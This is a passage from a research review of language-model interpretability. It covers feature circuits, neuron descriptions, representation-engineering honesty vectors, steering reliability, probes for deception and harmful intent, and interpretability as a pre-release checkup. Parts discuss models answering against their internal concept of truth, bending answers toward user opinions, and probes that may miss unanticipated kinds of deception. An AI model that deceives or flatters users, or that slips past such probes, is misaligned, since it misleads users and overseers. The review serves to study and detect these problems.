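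Another option is to explain less of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies only what changes when developers train an ordinary model to reason at length. Models trained this way often write "Wait" and reconsider. In one example, the model had just proposed the answer 70, but the graph showed that this number did not contribute meaningfully to the word "Wait". Much of the influence came from features that respond to the prompt's formatting. This hints that the model wrote "Wait" partly out of habit and not because it had detected a mistake. However, the graph treats everything the original model computes as background, so it would not show a check carried out there as a separate step.

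### Whether features answer Anderson

Anderson thought that each level of organization might need its own concepts, and that finding them takes inspiration. Supporters of learned features can reply that an algorithm now does part of this work. It was given no list of states, but it produced features for Texas and California, and swapping them had the predicted result. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so the measurements could have contradicted those labels and groups. On this reading, bottom-up researchers accept Anderson's point about levels and find the right level by analysis.

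The opposite reading is based on the fact that the algorithm produced several narrow features rather than a general "Texas" feature, and people who already knew what a state is put them together. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Longer lists of features therefore reproduce the model better, but the features are further from the concepts that a short explanation needs. In that respect, improving reconstruction by replacement makes reconstruction by comprehension harder.

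The reliance on manual grouping is still the weaker half of this case, because software is taking over that work. *ADAG* (2026) traces questions about state capitals, sorts the components into 64 groups and describes each group automatically, for example as "Dallas Texas". The components are neurons, so the grouping does not depend on learned features. *Probe Prompting* uses a language model to pick out the important concepts in a prompt, then groups features by how they respond when those concepts change. Starting from those concepts still uses knowledge of the whole, but that is ruled out only if the whole must be reconstructed by derivation.

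The leftover error matters more, but it does not straightforwardly support Anderson. Like the failed predictions from the worm's wiring diagram, it may only mean that the description of the parts is incomplete.

The better evidence for the top-down side is that errors grow when good local descriptions are chained together. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph agreed fairly well with the measured effect of removing the first, with a correlation of 0.72. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both the original model and its prompt-specific replacement, the two responded similarly one layer later, then differed more at each further layer. Gross and colleagues had a similar difficulty in far smaller networks.

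Both readings also assume that there is one right list to find at each layer. Bushnaq doubts this. He imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals using 50 attributes such as size and furriness. An elephant is then one particular combination of attributes. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, and others respond to anything large, including houses. The activation equals the sum of its animal features, and it also equals the sum of its attribute features:

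$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i(x)\,f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j(x)\,f'_j$$

A list that included both at full strength would count everything twice. If it included only the animals, a circuit that depends on size would appear to have 1,000 small connections, and if it included only the attributes, a circuit that stores facts about elephants would appear to have 50. One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are just common combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that treating the animals this way makes their circuits almost impossible to recognise, just as describing everything in terms of neurons does.

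Bushnaq proposes splitting the model's weights into simple circuits first, and then seeing which directions each circuit uses. Ameisen and colleagues noted in 2025 that methods of this kind had shown initial success in small networks. If Bushnaq is right, much of the error and untidiness in current graphs comes from forcing circuits that use different concepts to share one list, and better autoencoders will not remove it.

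## Predicting neurons from written descriptions

Researchers turned to learned features largely because they could not explain individual neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, then measured how much of the variation in the neuron's activation each explanation captured. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. That year, an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model scored neurons on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

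Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that most neurons in modern language models make sense as they are, and that researchers misdiagnosed the ones that didn't seem to. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products.

### The case against superposition

If superposition makes neurons confusing, a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated things simply because they rarely interfere with one another. The combinations would be nearly arbitrary, and smaller networks should be harder to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. One neuron in a small version might cover many kinds of car, where a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars.

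He blames the tangle in the original InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. Researchers who first studied the network could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He applied architectural changes that developers had since adopted to help deep networks learn. In the modified network, which had the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

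Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Another famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. His new explanation is that it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

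He thinks most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's function branches out during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

Neurons in many current language models also have two directions to explain. Such a neuron multiplies two numbers together:

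$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, and $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are two sets of weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The result $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in opposite directions in the two cases. Cammarata calls these the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

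In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

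The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different tests, so the rise between them does not measure progress on one scale. The OpenAI project asked whether a short text could account for most of the variation in a neuron's activation. Cammarata asks whether the things that activate a pole belong together, which is an easier test to pass. The models and tools had also changed.

Superposition could also remain in the residual stream even if every neuron had a single function. A large model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions in which neurons write must overlap. Cammarata's evidence bears more on whether neurons are good units of explanation than on how later components separate the signals they receive.

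### What the descriptions predict

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The team first tested how many activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of those in the chosen experts on each run. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2, for example, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would have fallen from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. The weakest activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, so the result does not show that the model could do without 92 per cent of its neurons. The remaining activations were also the model's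 own, so the experiment did not test any explanation of the neurons.

Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

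AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron. To test a description, the team gave it to another language model, the judge, and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a recipe, but that does not show whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The figure is also little guide to how well the description would detect something rare. Suppose a neuron fires in 10 of every 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95 per cent of the passages where it fires and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't. The judge would find nine or ten of the right passages and wrongly pick about 500 others.

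A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activation on each token from its description. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and good simulated activations should repair the damage. The simulations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.012 and at most 0.010 of that could be repaired, a simulation that lowered the loss by 0.0073 would score 73 per cent. The result applies only to strong activations.

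Leo Gao, in a reply to Bushnaq, said that using a baseline that sets a whole layer's activations to zero gives sparse autoencoders misleadingly high scores. The baseline here inflates scores less because removing one neuron does much less harm, but that also means the 73 per cent is a share of a small amount.

The judge could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, though not that it lists everything that does.

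### From one neuron to all of them

The simulation test is a reconstruction by replacement on the smallest scale. A written description was used to produce numbers, which the rest of the model then used. The study of arithmetic in Llama3-8B stopped a step earlier, since it matched thousands of neurons to written rules but never replaced the neurons with those rules.

Success with single neurons does not guarantee success at the next step, which would be to replace many at once. Later components may compensate for one badly simulated neuron, as they do when researchers remove an attention head. If simulations replaced every neuron, those components would also be simulated from descriptions. Errors could also build up from layer to layer, as they did when Anthropic's transcoders replaced every block of neurons.

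Goodfire's results suggest that researchers could drop the weak activations, which seem to matter little, and simulate only the strong ones, which the descriptions predict best. That would test whether the two findings still hold when combined and applied to the whole model.

Even if neurons could be successfully replaced with predictions from their descriptions, that would not settle whether a person could reconstruct the network by understanding its parts. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" is short because it relies on what the judge has already learned about Colorado, and the judge is itself a language model that nobody has fully explained. A person can also rely on prior knowledge when reading one description, but would still need to know how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

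### How many neurons, and on which texts

Several researchers criticised Cammarata's essay before the technical paper appeared. According to the news report on the essay, Potts, who has defended interpretability research against sceptics, called it little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. He said he was not offering a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

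The November paper partly answers Potts by replacing a hunch with measurements. It does less to answer Hilton, because knowing when each neuron fires strongly is much weaker than the understanding ARC wants. ARC wants explanations good enough to estimate a network's accuracy from its structure, and it has not managed this even for a network with 432 parameters.

In the most detailed criticism, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model and leave out its shared expert, a block of neurons active on every token. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8 per cent) and all of those in the shared expert, which comes to about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

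inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary, single-block models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

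The falling share means that researchers can ignore more of a large model at any one moment. But the rising number matters more to anyone who wants to explain the whole computation, because they must also account for the interactions of each extra neuron.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router sent them similar tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent estimate next.

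In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but raises another objection, that the results may depend on which prompts and documents were used. People want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody has anticipated, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. testingthewaters suggests testing descriptions on random gibberish, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and puzzles with invented rules that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post's proposed standard is that an explanation should help us predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would. Describing a neuron as a Colorado neuron does not obviously meet that standard if it fires when the prompt mentions Colorado.

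Researchers also risk finding neat explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues note that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and they want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues did compare neurons with random directions in the same model, which helps to show whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show whether it also assigns tidy roles to neurons that training has not shaped.

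Goodfire has a financial interest in the outcome. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had also promoted itself on the older view. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, credits the company with having disentangled superposition, which Cammarata now thinks was mostly a misreading. The model in the November paper is also open, so outsiders can check the results, as inneratom-ai has begun to do.

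### Describing what a neuron adds

Some support has come from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password cracking and one about who wrote the Gospels. In both cases it raises the score of "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

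This example supports Cammarata's view that some apparently confused neurons have a single job, and it shows that a description based only on a neuron's inputs can miss that job. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, which this measure would not count.

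They also found that a model's recall of a fact usually depends on a large group of neurons, so changing only a few rarely causes a wrong answer. Most neurons in the group represent something related to the fact, so they can be interpreted individually, but no single description explains how the model recalls it. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used such neurons for practical tasks without further training. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

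## Top-down experiments and direct comparisons between methods

Top-down researchers start with a concept, so they don't need to decide whether neurons or learned features are the right parts of a network. Zou and colleagues called their version representation engineering, and divided it into reading concepts from a model's activations and controlling the model by changing those activations.

### Reading a concept from paired prompts

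They modelled their basic reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), on brain scanning. For honesty, it works like this:

1. They take a set of true statements and put each one after two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest person.
2. They run the model on both prompts and record its activations at the same layer and position.
3. They subtract one set of activations from the other and scale the difference to length 1. They also flip the sign of every second difference, because the next step subtracts the average and would otherwise remove what the pairs have in common.
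4. They find the first principal component, which is the direction along which these differences vary most. This is the reading vector.
5. To score new text, they project its activations onto the reading vector.

In symbols,

$$d_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{\lVert h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \rVert}, \qquad v = \mathrm{PC}_1\big(\{(-1)^i d_i\}\big), \qquad \mathrm{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the honest and dishonest versions of pair $i$, and $v$ is the reading vector.

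Suppose the activations had only two numbers. In one pair, the honest prompt gives (5, 4) and the dishonest one gives (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. In another pair, the scaled difference is (0.6, 0.8). With two pairs of each kind, the first principal component is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. New text with activations (3, 1) scores about 2.8, and text with (1, −2) scores about −0.7, so the method rates the first as more honest.

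The opposite direction, (−0.71, −0.71), fits the differences equally well, so researchers use some labelled examples to decide which direction means "honest". Otherwise the method needs few labels, and 5 to 128 pairs are usually enough.

However, the direction may not represent honesty alone. In the same example, suppose the first number tracks honesty and the second tracks how formal the wording is, and the honest prompts happened to produce more formal text. The reading vector weights both numbers equally, so a formal lie with activations (−1, 4) would score 2.1, while a casual truth with activations (2, −1) would score only 0.7. Zou and colleagues had a similar problem on question-answering tests. A small fraction of their runs did much worse than the rest, which they attribute to small samples of examples that happened to share a superficial feature.

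### The honesty results of 2023

The reading vector was over 90 per cent accurate at detecting whether new prompts told the model to be honest or dishonest. It also responded in stories that gave the model a reason, but no instruction, to lie. In one story, a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook must report a grade. The detector flagged the lie, but it also flagged the phrase "say that I did better", where the model was only considering whether to lie. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and the researchers accept that it may not reliably track intent.

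Their best-known result used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The standard test counts whichever answer the model considers most probable. They compared several ways of making Meta's Llama-2-13B-Chat more honest:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No control | 35.9% |
| Adding the reading vector | 42.4% |
| Training a small add-on to the weights | 47.5% |
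| Adding a contrast vector | 54.0% |

The last row is the 18.1-point gain that the paper reports in its introduction, which was the best result on the test at the time. It comes from a contrast vector, which the method computes anew for each question. The method runs the question once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", then adds the difference between the two sets of activations. This takes more than three times as much computation. The reading vector, which is a fixed direction for honesty, gained only 6.5 points.

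Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged and chose answers by reading truthfulness from its activations. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 29.9 to as much as 69.8 per cent. They concluded that the model often gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth. But asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness from "very low" to "very high" raised accuracy to 59.2 per cent, which is nearly three quarters of the improvement, without access to the activations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, asking for ratings barely helped, while reading the activations raised accuracy from 31 per cent to between 55 and 59.

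User opinions in the prompt also affected activation readings less than they affected the model's answers. In another test, the smallest model had to judge which of two scenarios was happier. Adding a randomly chosen opinion from the user reduced the accuracy of the model's stated judgements from 80 to 58 per cent, but reduced the accuracy of readings taken at the word "happiness" only from 77 to 75 per cent.

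One of their experiments is closer to reconstruction, because it combines readings of separate concepts. The researchers found directions for utility (how good an outcome is), probability and risk. They then calculated the risk of an action from the first two:

$$\mathrm{Risk} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, -U)\big]$$

Here $U$ is the utility of an outcome, and the average is over possible outcomes. If an action has an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth +2 and a 20 per cent chance of one worth −5, its risk is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. On a logarithmic scale, the calculated risks had a clear positive linear relationship with the scores from the separate risk direction, especially in the model's earlier layers. This suggests that high-level variables can sometimes be combined without reference to neurons, as the top-down side hopes. It doesn't show that the model calculates risk this way, because any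 direction that tracks how bad a scenario sounds might correlate with both the calculated risks and the scores.

### Detecting, steering and removing

A direction needs testing by intervention as much as a circuit does. Zou and colleagues recommend testing whether a direction predicts the concept, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it does damage, and whether putting it back repairs the damage.

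They applied the first three to several directions for utility in Llama-2-13B-Chat. An ordinary trained probe best distinguished good scenarios from bad ones, but steering with its direction changed the model's output little or not at all. A direction made by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" worked well for both prediction and steering, but removing it hardly affected accuracy. The best direction overall was the difference between the average activations for good and bad scenarios.

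The probe therefore seems to have found something that the model represents but may not use. Removing the "Love" minus "Hate" direction also gives an ambiguous result, because the model may have the same information elsewhere, as with attention heads.

### Steering that works on average

The top-down argument depends on high-level properties following usable rules of their own. For steering, the simplest rule is that adding more of a direction produces more of the behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, and chat models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. They made each steering vector by averaging the difference in activations between the answer that showed the behaviour and the one that did not. They added the vector at seven strengths,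 from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how fast the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour rose with strength.

This slope is the steerability of a question. If one question has a slope of 1 and another −0.5, the average is 0.25 and steering appears to work, although it pushed the answer to the second question the wrong way. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

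Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had balanced their examples so that the target answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No" where that applied. Even so, some vectors worked better for one letter or word than the other, and the favoured answer varied with the behaviour. The researchers suggest that in many cases the vector does not correspond to the intended concept.

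Even so, behaviours that the vectors steered easily with ordinary prompts usually stayed easy to steer when the prompt encouraged or discouraged them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.69 for the larger. The vectors transferred less well when the model behaved differently under the two prompts, which matters because people often want steering to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

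Later work gives some idea of when steering is likely to fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are clearly separated. In the two-number example above, the differences point in almost the same direction. If they had pointed in many directions, we could still have averaged them, but the average would have described few of the pairs.

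*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures into four types. The most common, at 30 to 90 per cent, occurs when a prompt's activations point away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept for that prompt, but the model might instead represent it along a different direction.

Steering directions can carry specific information. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a direction for truth in training meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge. Average scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose by 6.6 points in both models tested, compared with less than half a point for a random direction. The truth direction came from TruthfulQA, so the result doesn't show that the direction transfers to other questions.

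### One probe for many kinds of deception

Probes can also fail to transfer to new datasets. *RepBench* (2026) warns that a direction taken from one dataset can pick up that dataset's format and typical words, so the benchmark tests whether readings work on other datasets. A single direction may also be too simple. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) cites studies suggesting that models represent truth in a space of several dimensions, which might help explain why a probe trained on plain facts can fail on statements containing "not".

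Deception seems to vary even more. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, began with probes that did well on simple datasets but also flagged some honest responses as deceptive. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one (guessing gives 0.5). Their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing a separate probe for each kind improved it by 0.108.

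They made those choices after seeing which probe did best, so the larger figure is an upper limit. Tests on artificial data suggest that someone who knows the type of deception in advance could reach that limit. The pair of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help much with kinds of deception that nobody has anticipated.

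### AxBench

These results concern top-down methods on their own. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods directly with sparse autoencoders, prompting and further training. It tested them on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts taken from written labels for autoencoder features.

The first task was detection. For each concept, a language model wrote text that expressed it, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples with and without the concept. The test included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

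The second task, steering, tested whether each method could make the models include the concept in their answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which a low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

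| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Training a small add-on (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The same, with the feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
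| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Autoencoders did badly, but the table does not show that top-down methods beat bottom-up ones in general. LAT, the method from *Representation Engineering*, was only slightly better than the autoencoder at detection and was worse at steering. But Wu and colleagues paired their examples for LAT at random, and Zou and colleagues had found that pairs that differed only in the concept could work better. The difference between averages did well at detection but was far behind prompting at steering. The trained probe was excellent at detection and poor at steering, as it had been for utility.

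Choosing the autoencoder feature with labelled examples instead of by its written label raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the original failure came from the written labels. Better detection did not improve steering. Counting words, which does not use the model's internals, scored almost as high as the best method that does, which is a reason for caution about the test.

Wu and colleagues note that the labels are biased towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. AxBench therefore provides little evidence about honesty or power-seeking, the concepts that motivated the top-down approach.

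### A partial reply for autoencoders

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gave autoencoder features better labels by matching them to the tags people add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and keeping the best matches. For example, a feature active throughout posts tagged "baseball" would get that label. The paper also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

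With these changes, autoencoders steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA add-on in AxBench, but still less well overall than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random features with the existing labels, they got results similar to the original ones. Labels therefore seem to explain a good part of the gap.

But the two studies test different things. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether an autoencoder can supply a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that matched a tag well, so their result shows that some features work as labelled, but not that an autoencoder has a good feature for whatever concept a user needs. They also found cases where the language model judge gave a score of 0 to text that clearly contained the concept, so the ratings both studies rely on are imperfect.

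They defend steering mainly as a research tool. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product. But steering can confirm that a feature's label describes what the feature does.

Methods that are better at detecting a concept can also be better at steering with it. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested an AI agent on ten AxBench concepts and found that the methods ranked in the same order for steering as for detection.

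### Probing 113 datasets

If autoencoder features correspond to a model's real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should be good at ignoring accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The paper mostly studied Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

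To build an autoencoder probe, they found the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a simple classifier on those. They compared it with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. Picking the best autoencoder for each task using the test results would have been unfair. Instead, they tested whether someone who uses whichever method does best on separate validation data would get better final results by adding autoencoder probes to the set of methods.

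With plenty of balanced data, it made them slightly worse. The method picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The researchers had expected little benefit in this setting, so they also tried as few as two training examples, very uneven numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, and training data with up to half of the labels flipped. Autoencoders brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

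Feature-based probes did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed from the training examples. One was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested in another language. It relied partly on a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also on one for scientific experiments. Using a language model to remove features that looked irrelevant helped on two of the three tasks examined, so the written labels had some practical value.

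Kantamneni and Engels add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is. An autoencoder that reconstructs a model's activations more accurately may therefore be no better at isolating the concepts people care about.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test on a single safety problem, detecting whether a user was asking Gemma-2-9B for something harmful. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-looking text contained.

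They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. The new disguises included asking the model to repeat a text in capitals or find synonyms for its main words.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both the familiar and the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and worked on similar prompts, but transferred less well to the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite from good features. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

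In another experiment, the team trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe also did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts, even though it could use every feature at once. This suggests that the reconstruction loses some information about harmful intent.

The autoencoder's features did help the team see that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, so the winning probe benefited from a clean-up that the autoencoder had made easier. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such problems.

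Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that most evaluations may underrate autoencoders because they use clean labels and test data much like the training data. These two studies partly answer that objection, since one included randomly flipped labels and both included unfamiliar test data, but random flips are tidier than the mistakes in real data. On images, *SwordBench* (2026) notes that autoencoder features should in theory give cleaner directions than ordinary probes, but that the evidence suggests they often do not.

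### What a contest can show

Winning one of these comparisons shows that a method is useful for the task. Prompting won the steering comparison in AxBench, but it does not explain how a model works. If losing to a simpler method proved that a network cannot be explained from its parts, it would also prove that the network cannot be explained from its representations. None of the three comparisons tested whether explanations of several parts combine into an explanation of the whole.

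These results do count against a particular set of parts. Smith and colleagues reason that if autoencoders had found the concepts a model uses, a few features should have been enough to detect harmful intent. They acknowledge other explanations. The model may not treat harmful intent as one concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the probe blends many concepts.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks doubts that the experiment tests even this much. He thinks even a perfect list of features, with nothing missing, might not give better classifiers than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and they may not. He also doesn't count a probe as interpretability when people use it only to classify, because they learn nothing from its direction.

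Another participant in the same discussion suggested that an autoencoder might find a concept of the model's own that only partly overlaps with the researchers' idea of harm. For example, a model might group dangerous requests with harmless ones that it has learned to refuse. A feature for that group would do worse on the researchers' labels but might predict refusals better. The participant proposed testing whether features can predict, partway through a prompt, that the model will refuse. This test would come closer to reconstruction because it measures how well features predict the model's behavior rather than how well they match a dataset's labels.

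Marks thinks features are most likely to help where no dataset can isolate the concept. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had a classifier that relied on gender instead of profession, and no labelled data that separated the two. They removed the features that looked related to gender, which reduced the classifier's reliance on it. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than they had thought.

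It would be harder to distinguish a model that reports what it computes to be true from one that reports what its user believes. If the two reports always agree in the available examples, researchers cannot build the pairs that a top-down method needs, but they might still recognise the relevant features. Someone replying to Marks questioned whether this would arise in practice, since researchers who put that much effort into interpretability could put as much into collecting better examples.

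## What laboratories use to investigate their own models

AI companies have a practical reason to look inside their models, because they must decide whether each one is safe to release. Their researchers have full access to the most capable models, and some have spent years on both bottom-up and top-down methods, so the methods they choose are some evidence about what works. Those choices are weaker evidence about what is possible, since a team that needs answers this year may drop a method that would succeed in ten years.

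### The forecast of an "MRI for AI"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He worried that this might be too slow, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027.

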